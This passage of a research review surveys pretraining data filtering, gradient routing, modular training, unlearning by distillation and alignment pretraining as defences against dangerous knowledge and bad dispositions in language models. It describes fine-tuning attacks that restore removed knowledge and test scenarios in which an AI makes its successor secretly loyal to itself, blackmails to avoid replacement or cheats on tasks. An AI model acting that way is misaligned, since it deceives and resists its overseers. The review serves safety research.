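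Their results also raise a doubt about how selective token filtering is. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which is higher when the model gives those answers a lower probability. In the largest model, document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 for medicine and 0.44 for biology, while token removal raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. With both methods, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine. This does not refute Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at equal medical loss over many thresholds. A document filter strict enough to match token removal in medicine might have damaged biology more. But both methods evidently damage neighbouring subjects, so a developer filtering virology should expect the model to lose some knowledge of ordinary biology.

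### Can an ignorant model learn to refuse?

Filtering might make refusal harder to teach if it also weakens a model's ability to recognise the subject. Earlier studies of toxic text had found a similar effect. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering gave the worst result, because that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

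Rathi and Radford suggest that, after token removal, a model only needs to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a sentence made of familiar words is toxic. Linear probes support this idea. On filtered models, they separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as on the unfiltered model, but they did clearly worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

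That limits what a developer can do with a filtered model. The model can learn to refuse a whole filtered subject, but it may struggle to learn to answer questions about one part of the subject and refuse questions about another. For example, it could have trouble learning to discuss vaccines but refuse questions about enhancing viruses.

### Does removing the information guarantee slow relearning?

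Perfect filtering meets a version of Deeb and Roger's standard for removal, zero mutual information, because weights cannot depend on documents that played no part in training. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) proved that meeting this standard does not guarantee slow relearning.

One of their examples is a model with a single weight, θ, which is also its output. The error on an example with label *y* is ½(θ − *y*)², and training with step size η changes the weight to

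θ + η(*y* − θ).

The weight starts at zero. Training includes one harmful example, whose label *Y* is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and many safe examples, whose label is always 0. With a step size of 0.1, the harmful example moves the weight to 0.1*Y*. Each safe example then multiplies the weight by 0.9. After 50 of them, it is

0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰ × *Y* ≈ 0.0005*Y*.

The model's output is now almost zero, so its behaviour barely shows that it was trained on the harmful example. But the sign of the weight still gives the label with certainty. The mutual information between the weight and the label is the full one bit, the same as if the harmful example had come last.

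Fine-tuning on the harmful example, again with a step size of 0.1, brings the error down to 0.1 in seven steps if that example came last in training, and in eight if 50 safe examples followed it. A model that never saw the harmful example, and so contains no information about its label, also takes eight. The first two models therefore relearn at different speeds despite containing the same information, and the third is as fast as the second despite containing less. The differences are tiny in this model, but they show that the amount of information does not determine the speed.

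Another example is more worrying for filtering, because a model with no information about the task learns it in a single training step. The input *x* is +1 or −1, the correct output is *x*, and the model outputs *ax*. If the weight *a* is zero, the output is always zero and gives no information about the correct answer. The error on any example is ½(*a* − 1)², so one training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. It learns this fast because the input is already in the form the task needs. A filtered language model could likewise learn dangerous facts quickly if ordinary biology has taught it the features those facts build on.

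Both examples are deliberately simple, and neither shows that real filtered models relearn quickly. They do show that leaving data out of pretraining doesn't by itself guarantee that an attacker will need many fine-tuning steps. That guarantee would need further assumptions about how the model changes during fine-tuning.

Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned the published *Deep Ignorance* models and report that the filtered model's measured advantage depended on how the weights were parameterized. They suggest that filtering may therefore add little or no tamper resistance of its own. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they limit the result to what information removal can certify and allow that filtering may still slow an attack.

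The evidence better supports the restrained version. They ran each condition three times, changing only the order of the training examples, and stopped after 293 updates on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions. O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on hundreds of millions of tokens of research papers. A short run on benchmark questions mostly measures how quickly a model adapts to the benchmark. It is weaker evidence about whether the model could learn the subject from the literature, the slower task in the original experiment.

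Another reason the scores are hard to interpret is that Rosati and colleagues used the full question set, including questions that other models could answer without reading them. With the weights as published, the filtered model scored 45.3 per cent on 100 held-out questions, about what a model would get by always choosing the longest answer. The unfiltered model scored 60.0 per cent. With so few questions, each run's score has a standard error of about five points from the choice of questions alone. The two models' scores were closest on the training questions, where memorising answers helps as much as understanding them.

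Even so, the objection exposes a real gap in the original test. O'Brien and colleagues compared the models only with their weights as published, but an attacker can reparameterize them. EleutherAI had invited others to look for cases where filtering is less resistant than the team's experiments suggested, and this may be one. The team does not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. Repeating the 10,000-step fine-tuning under several parameterizations and scoring the results with the cloze test would show whether filtering keeps its advantage.

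## What gets past a filter, and methods that combine the two approaches

A model can still learn dangerous knowledge from filtered data. The filter may mislabel a harmful document or keep an otherwise harmless one that contains a few harmful sentences. The model may also infer a missing fact from text that the filter was right to keep.

### Mislabelled documents

A filter's recall is the share of harmful documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent on the test set. It therefore missed 2 per cent of harmful documents, equivalent to 20,000 in every million, and flagged about 1.3 harmless documents for each harmful one it caught.

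These figures do not carry over directly to the web, because precision depends on how common harmful documents are. Harmful documents made up 36 per cent of the test set but surely far less of the pretraining data, where the list flagged 84,200 of every million documents. The table holds the number flagged and the recall fixed and varies the number of harmful documents.

| Harmful documents per million | Caught | Missed | Harmless documents lost for each harmful one caught |
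|---|---|---|---|
| 37,800 | 37,040 | 760 | 1.3 |
| 9,600 | 9,410 | 190 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 85 |

The first row shows what a precision of 44 per cent would imply. The second is probably more accurate, since the list and the classifier together removed about 9,400 documents per million when the classifier's threshold was 0.5. If harmful text is rarer, the filter misses fewer harmful documents but discards far more harmless ones for each harmful one it catches. Even 20 missed per million would add up to 8,200 harmful documents across the 410 million in the pretraining data.

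The true recall may also be lower than 98 per cent, because the test set included only web pages that the list had already flagged. The test therefore could not count harmful web pages that lack the listed terms, and the 98 per cent in effect measures recall on research papers and rewritten versions of them. Using only flagged web pages also lowered the measured precision, which was 58 per cent when web pages were left out.

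To test how much harm a few missed documents do, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of their classifier's labels before training. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. A small increase in errors above that level made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less and less. Making the filter stricter by lowering its threshold helped, because a very strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some text on other subjects, which larger models can still learn from. But stricter filters also made the models worse at predicting non-medical text.

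Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need more accurate filters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites research on deliberately planted documents, which found that the number needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If ordinary harmful documents behave similarly, a filter that misses a fixed share of them will let through enough to influence the model once the dataset is large enough.

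### Stray fragments and inference

OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 learned some French from training data that was supposed to be English. Rathi and Radford recount that its English documents occasionally contained a French phrase, such as a quoted saying, and that suitable prompts could draw basic French from the model. A filter that sorts whole documents by their main language would keep these documents. Filtering individual tokens can remove the French phrases, provided the classifier recognises them.

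Filtering scientific knowledge out of Wikipedia runs into the same problem. Shilov and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and another without its articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment either. The second was slightly worse at predicting biology text, so the first must have learned some biology from articles filed under neighbouring subjects.

Inference is harder to prevent because no single sentence needs to contain the missing fact. A model trained on the distances from an unnamed city to Madrid, Berlin and Rome could in principle work out that the city is Paris. Likewise, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that a model might learn enough from general biology alone to help with a biological weapon. A filter broad enough to prevent this could leave the model useless for biology.

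Their evidence for this kind of transfer comes from a much simpler task. They trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits, using only five of the ten digits. Its compressed codes still allowed accurate reconstruction of the other five, presumably because digits share strokes.

Something similar happens with text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories, leaving out certain topics. One filtered model predicted stories on an excluded topic as well as an unfiltered model would have after 65 per cent of its training. Most of what a model needs to predict such a story is ordinary English, which it can learn from stories on other topics.

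The team found that filtered models fell further behind on the excluded subjects as size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although one might expect filtering to work less well on larger models because they can infer more. They suspect that small models gain mostly general language skills from any text, while larger ones gain more knowledge specific to the subject. But a model could predict virology papers poorly on average and still work out the one step that matters to an attacker.

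### Gradient routing

Gradient routing keeps the harmful text in the training data but tries to confine what it teaches to weights that developers can delete. Cloud and colleagues applied it to language models in three stages:

1. They added extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. They trained the model on all the text. For selected tokens in documents labelled as harmful, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers to zero or below, so that the extra neurons did most of the learning.
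3. They deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

The routing changes only the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. If *a* is the output of a neuron, the network passes on

*y* = *ma* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*),

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but blocks the signal that would adjust the weights behind it. Since *y* always equals *a*, the prediction does not change. But the adjustment reaching those weights is multiplied by *m*, so setting *m* to 0 prevents the example from changing them through that neuron.

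If developers have labels good enough to route the text, they could also use them to filter it. Routing has an advantage when some labels are missing, because unlabelled harmful text tends to change the same removable weights as the labelled text. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They propose that the labelled text creates useful features in the removable part of the network, and that these features help predict similar unlabelled text. This reduces the error on the unlabelled text, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

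A model with two weights shows how this works. Its skill with harmful text is *f* + *r*, where only *f* can be deleted. Both weights start at zero, and full skill is 1. Each harmful example raises the weights it can change in proportion to the remaining shortfall, 1 − *f* − *r*. Labelled examples change only *f*, and unlabelled ones change both. If a fifth of the harmful examples are unlabelled, *r* grows a fifth as fast as *f*, and training ends with *f* at 5/6 and *r* at 1/6. Deleting *f* then leaves a sixth of the skill. A filter would have removed the labelled examples, but with enough training the unlabelled ones would still have brought the model to full skill.

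Language models show absorption too. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of a model's representations, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that coordinate. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus" and "vaccine". They then deleted the removable part, repaired the model and fine-tuned it on two examples from the sensitive biology papers, which is a very weak attack. The model's loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on other such papers, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. The increase on the biology papers was almost as large, at 0.171, when the 20 routed tokens were left out of the measurement.

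They compared routing with filtering on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests or trees as harmful. Whenever some of the harmful stories lacked labels, routing removed more of the concept than filtering did, even after fine-tuning on 64 of the harmful stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering resisted fine-tuning best. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed text.

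### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version of gradient routing, called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In each block of layers, they set aside one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons in the feedforward part. Which weights an example can change depends on its label:

| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
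|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | All | Removable only |
| Labelled harmless | Permanent only | Permanent only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row teaches the model to handle harmless text without the removable weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

The original method blocks the training signal at a neuron's output, which also disturbs the signal to earlier layers and still lets harmful text change some permanent weights. SGTM calculates all the adjustments from that text normally, then discards those to the permanent weights. This makes training much more efficient. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model trained with the original method finished at about the performance that a model trained without biology articles had reached after a fifth of its training.

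To measure absorption, the team trained a 64-million-weight model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the permanent weights. The figure for a filter is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

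They also looked for the mechanism by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights if nothing were masked. Relative to their size, the removable weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. This supports absorption, but absorption can't be the whole explanation, because the permanent weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Spanish may also be an unusually easy case because it shares few words with English, whereas dangerous virology uses much the same vocabulary as ordinary biology.

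The Wikipedia test is closer to the real problem. A model with 254 million weights was trained on 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7 per cent of them from articles that Wikipedia's own classifier marked as biology. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. The figure should be high for biology and low for other text.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
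|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM on biology | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on other subjects because their training replaced the removed articles with more text about those subjects. SGTM left the least knowledge of biology, but it damaged neighbouring subjects much more than filtering out biology alone did. It suits a developer who cares more about harmful text missed in labelling than about losing some knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

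SGTM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering. When fine-tuned on a mixture of biology and other text, the SGTM model took 350 steps to predict biology as well as the ordinary model. The filtered models took 325 and 350 steps, and a model treated with RMU took 50. SGTM had slightly weakened the model's general ability, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability. The SGTM model then took about as long as the model whose filter removed only biology. Its error on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

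These models were too small for a meaningful score on WMDP-Bio, so nobody yet knows whether the method removes specific dangerous facts from a large model. Shilov and colleagues also expect that, as with filtering, a model could still use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt.

### Modules for approved users

A vaccine researcher may need the same virology that a developer wants to keep from the general public. In principle, SGTM lets the developer give researchers the full model and the public a version with the removable weights deleted. But with the settings above, even the full model was only about as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the computation. Looser masking and a larger removable part raised that figure to 70 per cent, but also left more biology in the public version.

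Roland and colleagues designed their method, GRAM, for this purpose. In each feedforward layer, GRAM adds a small module for every restricted subject to a large core that is always on. The layer's output is

*h*out = core(*h*in) + Σ *m*ᵢ × moduleᵢ(*h*in),

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if the developer has switched on module *i* for this user and 0 otherwise.

In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights learned from 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Training followed these rules:

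- For text on virology, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from it, but the rest of the model learns from only half of the batches.
- For general text, the core always learns. In a fifth of the batches, a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the core works well whether or not a module is on.
- For unlabelled text, every part of the model takes part and learns.

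With complete labels, GRAM closely matched separate models trained on filtered data. It took one training run instead of the five needed to train a model with general knowledge only and four models with one extra subject each. GRAM's four modules can be switched on in any of 16 combinations, and switching on all four did not make the model worse at virology.

A simpler method did equally well in the basic comparison. It trains the core on general text, freezes it, and then trains a small set of add-on weights (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. But these adapters interfered with one another when several were on, and the method had no protection against missing labels.

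When the team removed half the labels, models trained with filtering or adapters still predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85 per cent of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60 per cent. This is clearly better but still far from full removal, although part of the 60 per cent reflects general language ability.

GRAM also resisted attack about as well as filtering when the team fine-tuned the models on roughly half a million tokens from each restricted subject. This attack was small compared with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge. An attacker who obtained the weights with the restricted modules included would not need to fine-tune, so a developer would have to delete those modules before publishing the model.

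GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, though the team trained only one model with each method at the two largest sizes. They haven't tested whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. That training could move some of the modules' knowledge into the core, or make the core depend on the modules.

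### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's probabilities for each next word. In Kodama and colleagues' small networks, distillation removed a clause more thoroughly than ordinary unlearning did. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) investigates why this works in language models.

Researchers trained one model on English and Korean text, and a second on English only. They then fine-tuned the first to match the second's outputs in both languages, until those outputs were almost indistinguishable. An unlearning method that considers only outputs can do no better than this. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the one that had previously learned the language picked it up much faster.

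A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The fine-tuned model had kept weights that were useful for Korean, like the edited two-weight network whose late weight stayed at 1. The third model started without such weights, and imitating those outputs did little to develop them.

In practice, developers have no model that is completely free of the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues trained copies to imitate ordinary unlearned models instead. They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, and each time the copy relearned the skill more slowly than the unlearned model it imitated. Some copies relearned it almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

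The copy can be free of an unwanted skill only to the extent that its teacher's outputs are. In one experiment, the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After RMU, the teacher still got 6.8 per cent of the unwanted problems right, and only 62 per cent of the wanted ones. After another method, the figures were 1.3 and 80 per cent. The copy of the RMU model relearned the unwanted operations faster than the other copies did, though more slowly than its teacher.

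Training a copy from random weights is expensive. To reduce the cost, the team's method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting again. The student's initial weights are

θ = (1 − α)θᵤ + αβ*N*,

where θᵤ stands for the unlearned weights, *N* is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to discard. The student then learns from the undamaged teacher until it recovers at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the material to keep. A larger α makes the removed skill harder to relearn but the repair longer.

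At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining took. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, because unlearning requires a small sample of harmful text, whereas a filter has to classify every document.

This comparison favours UNDO in two ways. First, it counts only training steps and ignores the compute needed to run the teacher at each distillation step. By the usual estimate, adjusting the weights takes twice as much compute as making a prediction, so the teacher adds about a third to each step. That would bring the total to between 80 and 107 per cent of the compute needed for retraining. Second, the comparison leaves out the original training run, whereas a developer who filters from the start trains only once. UNDO therefore makes most sense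 for a model that already exists, or for a company that was going to distil its model anyway, as many do to make cheaper versions.

The results were weaker on a real pretrained model, Google's small open Gemma 2 2B. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP-Bio but lowered the MMLU score by about 5 per cent, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining used. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that more training would close the gap.

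### What developers disclose

Most leading developers use some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Developers say much less about how well this filtering works.

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company's study of how attackers might misuse them, reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. The description gives neither the filters' error rates nor the share of documents they removed.

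The larger model still knew a great deal of biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that biology was the area of risk in which the model was most capable, and that it did well on questions about harmful scenarios when testers tried to draw out its full ability. OpenAI compared it with other companies' open models and concluded that it did not significantly advance what such models could already do. That comparison is relevant to the decision to release the model, but measuring the filter's effect would require comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data.

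Anthropic did publish such a comparison, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built six kinds of classifier for CBRN material, from a simple list of names to a prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tested most of them on artificial documents written by a language model. The prompted Claude model did best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 out of 1. It was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier that scored 0.94.

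They then trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the filter, on the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, the filter removed a third of the original margin over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model could lose only 8.7 points, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with expert knowledge.

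A model trained on data filtered in two steps, with the small classifier and the prompted Claude model, did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Combining the two should have made the filter more accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest the reason is that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to test the classifiers. A developer's claim that its classifier is 95 per cent accurate therefore means little without a description of the test documents.

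Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized. They do not say what share of the data they removed or whether Anthropic filters the data for its commercial models this way. They also did not test how quickly fine-tuning would restore the knowledge, leaving that to future work.

Anthropic has since become more doubtful about filtering for chemical and biological weapons. In 2026, an employee who works on preventing misuse said publicly that removing only text directly about such weapons had little effect on what the models could do. Filtering more broadly would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, and models that do their own research could find some of the missing information anyway. The company preferred classifiers that monitor conversations with the finished model, a safeguard that is not available once the weights are public. The statement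 included no test results, model sizes or filter details, so outside researchers cannot tell whether the approach itself failed or only the versions Anthropic tried.

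## Changing a model's dispositions through its training data

Filtering training data can keep many facts about dangerous biology out of a model, but it may work less well for dispositions such as deceptiveness or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A disposition requires no precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it from many kinds of text. They suggest this difference may explain why their filter worked when earlier filters for toxic text had disappointing results.

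A filter is more likely to remove every relevant document when there are few of them. As a rough calculation, suppose a filter catches 98 per cent of the relevant documents and misses the rest at random. If a fact appears in five documents, the chance that the filter removes all five is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. If a million documents contain examples of deceit, the filter leaves about 20,000 of those documents.

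A single example can also teach a model more about a disposition than about a set of facts. If a single number *s* set a model's preference for honesty in every situation, an example that changed *s* would change the model's behaviour everywhere, whereas learning a fact about one virus teaches a model little about the next. Real dispositions are less uniform, but a few examples that a filter misses, or that are added later in fine-tuning, could still affect the model's behaviour in many situations.

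### Filtering out toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model harder or easier to correct. They trained models with about a billion weights on roughly 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The forum's share of the data ranged from 0 to 25 per cent. An automatic rater then scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100.

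Each cell in the table gives the result for the model trained on clean text, followed by the result for the model trained on text that was 10 per cent 4chan. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of prompts that test for toxic writing. Steering shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it writes, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The last column gives the loss on ordinary text.

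| Correction | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

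The clean model is less toxic without correction, but the 4chan model is less toxic with any of these corrections. Medium and strong steering also damage the 4chan model more than the clean one, so a fair comparison needs versions with similar losses. On Toxigen, the 4chan model keeps a clear advantage: it is less toxic with weak steering than the clean model is with strong steering. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage nearly disappears at the stronger settings. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gives 13.3 at a loss of 2.88. The DPO result is more convincing because the two models' losses are almost equal.

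Li and colleagues explain the effect by how cleanly the model represents toxicity. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of length 1 that encodes feature *i*, they define the feature's entanglement as

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|.

With an entanglement of 0.8, moving a representation one unit along the toxicity direction also moves it 0.8 units along the direction of another feature, so steering unintentionally changes that feature too. In a small network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. In the language models, linear probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average after training with 25 per cent 4chan, with noticeably larger gains in a few parts of the network. But toxicity after steering was lowest at 10 per cent 4chan and rose again beyond that.

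In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of these documents. After the same safety training, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems and tested again whether they refused harmful requests.

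| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe documents plus careful rewrites of those scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful documents | 25.1% |
| The same, plus explanations of why the behaviour is wrong | 20.0% |

Strict filtering made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model never learned to recognise harmful patterns or respond to them. The five-point rise is small, though, and the filtered data also covered fewer subjects. The text they substituted for the harmful documents made a much larger difference. The success rate of misuse attempts fell further, to about 8 per cent, when they also marked harmful passages with a special tag in pretraining and steered the model away from text likely to produce the tag. When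 they introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the rate stayed at about 30 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on Maini's models. The filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing several examples of compliance could also make the filtered models comply. These results fit the proposed difference between knowledge and propensities, but they could also have other causes, because the biology and toxicity studies used models of different sizes, different filters and different attacks. None of the studies filtered the same data for both kinds of concept.

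### Alignment pretraining

Much of what the web says about artificial intelligence concerns machines that deceive or turn on people. A model told that it is an AI assistant might predict that such a system would behave badly, and act accordingly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, by training four models with 6.9 billion weights:

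- The unfiltered model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens in midtraining, another name for annealing.
- For the filtered model, a keyword list removed documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. It removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents, which the team replaced by repeating others.
- The third model saw the unfiltered data plus artificial documents about AI systems that misbehave, amounting to about 1 per cent of the tokens.
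- The fourth saw the unfiltered data plus the same amount of text about AI systems that behave well in similar situations, often after considering the harmful option.

The artificial documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. The team measured misalignment with 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The team presented every scenario in eight formats, with the two actions in both orders, and counted how often the model chose the harmful one.

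Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, the team generated about 2,800 artificial documents of each kind. They generated none for the 1,503 textbook scenarios and used those to test whether the effect carried over to new questions.

| Model | Harmful choices, article scenarios | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
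|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Extra aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly reduced harmful choices, so it can affect a disposition. But adding good examples worked much better, and it worked about as well without filtering as with it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about what an AI should do in such situations, whereas the fourth model's contained millions of examples.

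A model that ignored the content of the scenarios would choose the harmful action half the time. The unfiltered model chose it 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained on misaligned documents 51 per cent, so both were close to chance. The misaligned documents removed a slight preference for good behaviour but did not create a clear preference for bad behaviour. Only the aligned documents produced a strong preference in either direction.

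The effect on the textbook scenarios shows that the fourth model had not just memorised answers to particular questions. But these scenarios had the same format, author and field as the others, so they are a weaker test of how the model would behave in a different kind of situation.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action in 34 per cent of the article scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the model with extra aligned examples. Post-training had made the latter slightly worse, perhaps because the safety data mainly covered toxic language and dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking.

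After post-training, the model given extra misaligned examples behaved better than the unfiltered one, with or without the instruction to be harmless. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it, which is the explanation Li and colleagues gave for toxicity. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so part of the difference could be chance.

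Adding the good examples lowered average accuracy on seven tests of general ability from 49 to 45 per cent, with the largest drops on elementary science and physical common sense. Adding them only near the end of training kept the average at 47 per cent and was nearly as effective. After post-training, a model given the examples only in the last 1 per cent of training made harmful choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for one given about ten times as many throughout.

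Multiple-choice scenarios cannot show what a model would do when nobody points out the choice. To cheat on a long task, an AI agent has to notice the opportunity, decide to take it, and carry out the steps. Tice's models were too weak to be tested on such tasks. They may also have learned which option an AI chooses in these scenarios without becoming less likely to misbehave when doing actual tasks.

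### Larger models and harder tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) repeated part of the experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice's aligned documents, a second on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on mathematics and code. They left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

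On Tice's scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the effect of the documents' message mostly disappeared. The aligned copy did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set of documents. The three copies had similar average scores on tests where they acted as agents.

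The researchers suggest that both sets of documents made the model more aware of alignment as a subject, which may have helped it learn good behaviour later. This would also explain why Tice's third model improved so much in post-training. But midtraining on 340 million tokens is a small intervention, and different documents might work better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were meant to follow. After identical fine-tuning, the models had different values depending on which principles the documents discussed, and the method substantially reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests.

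In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly such a disposition holds, using an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained models of up to 110 billion weights on documents about dispatchers who either follow a fair charter or choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice, so that only the earlier documents could determine which policy the models followed.

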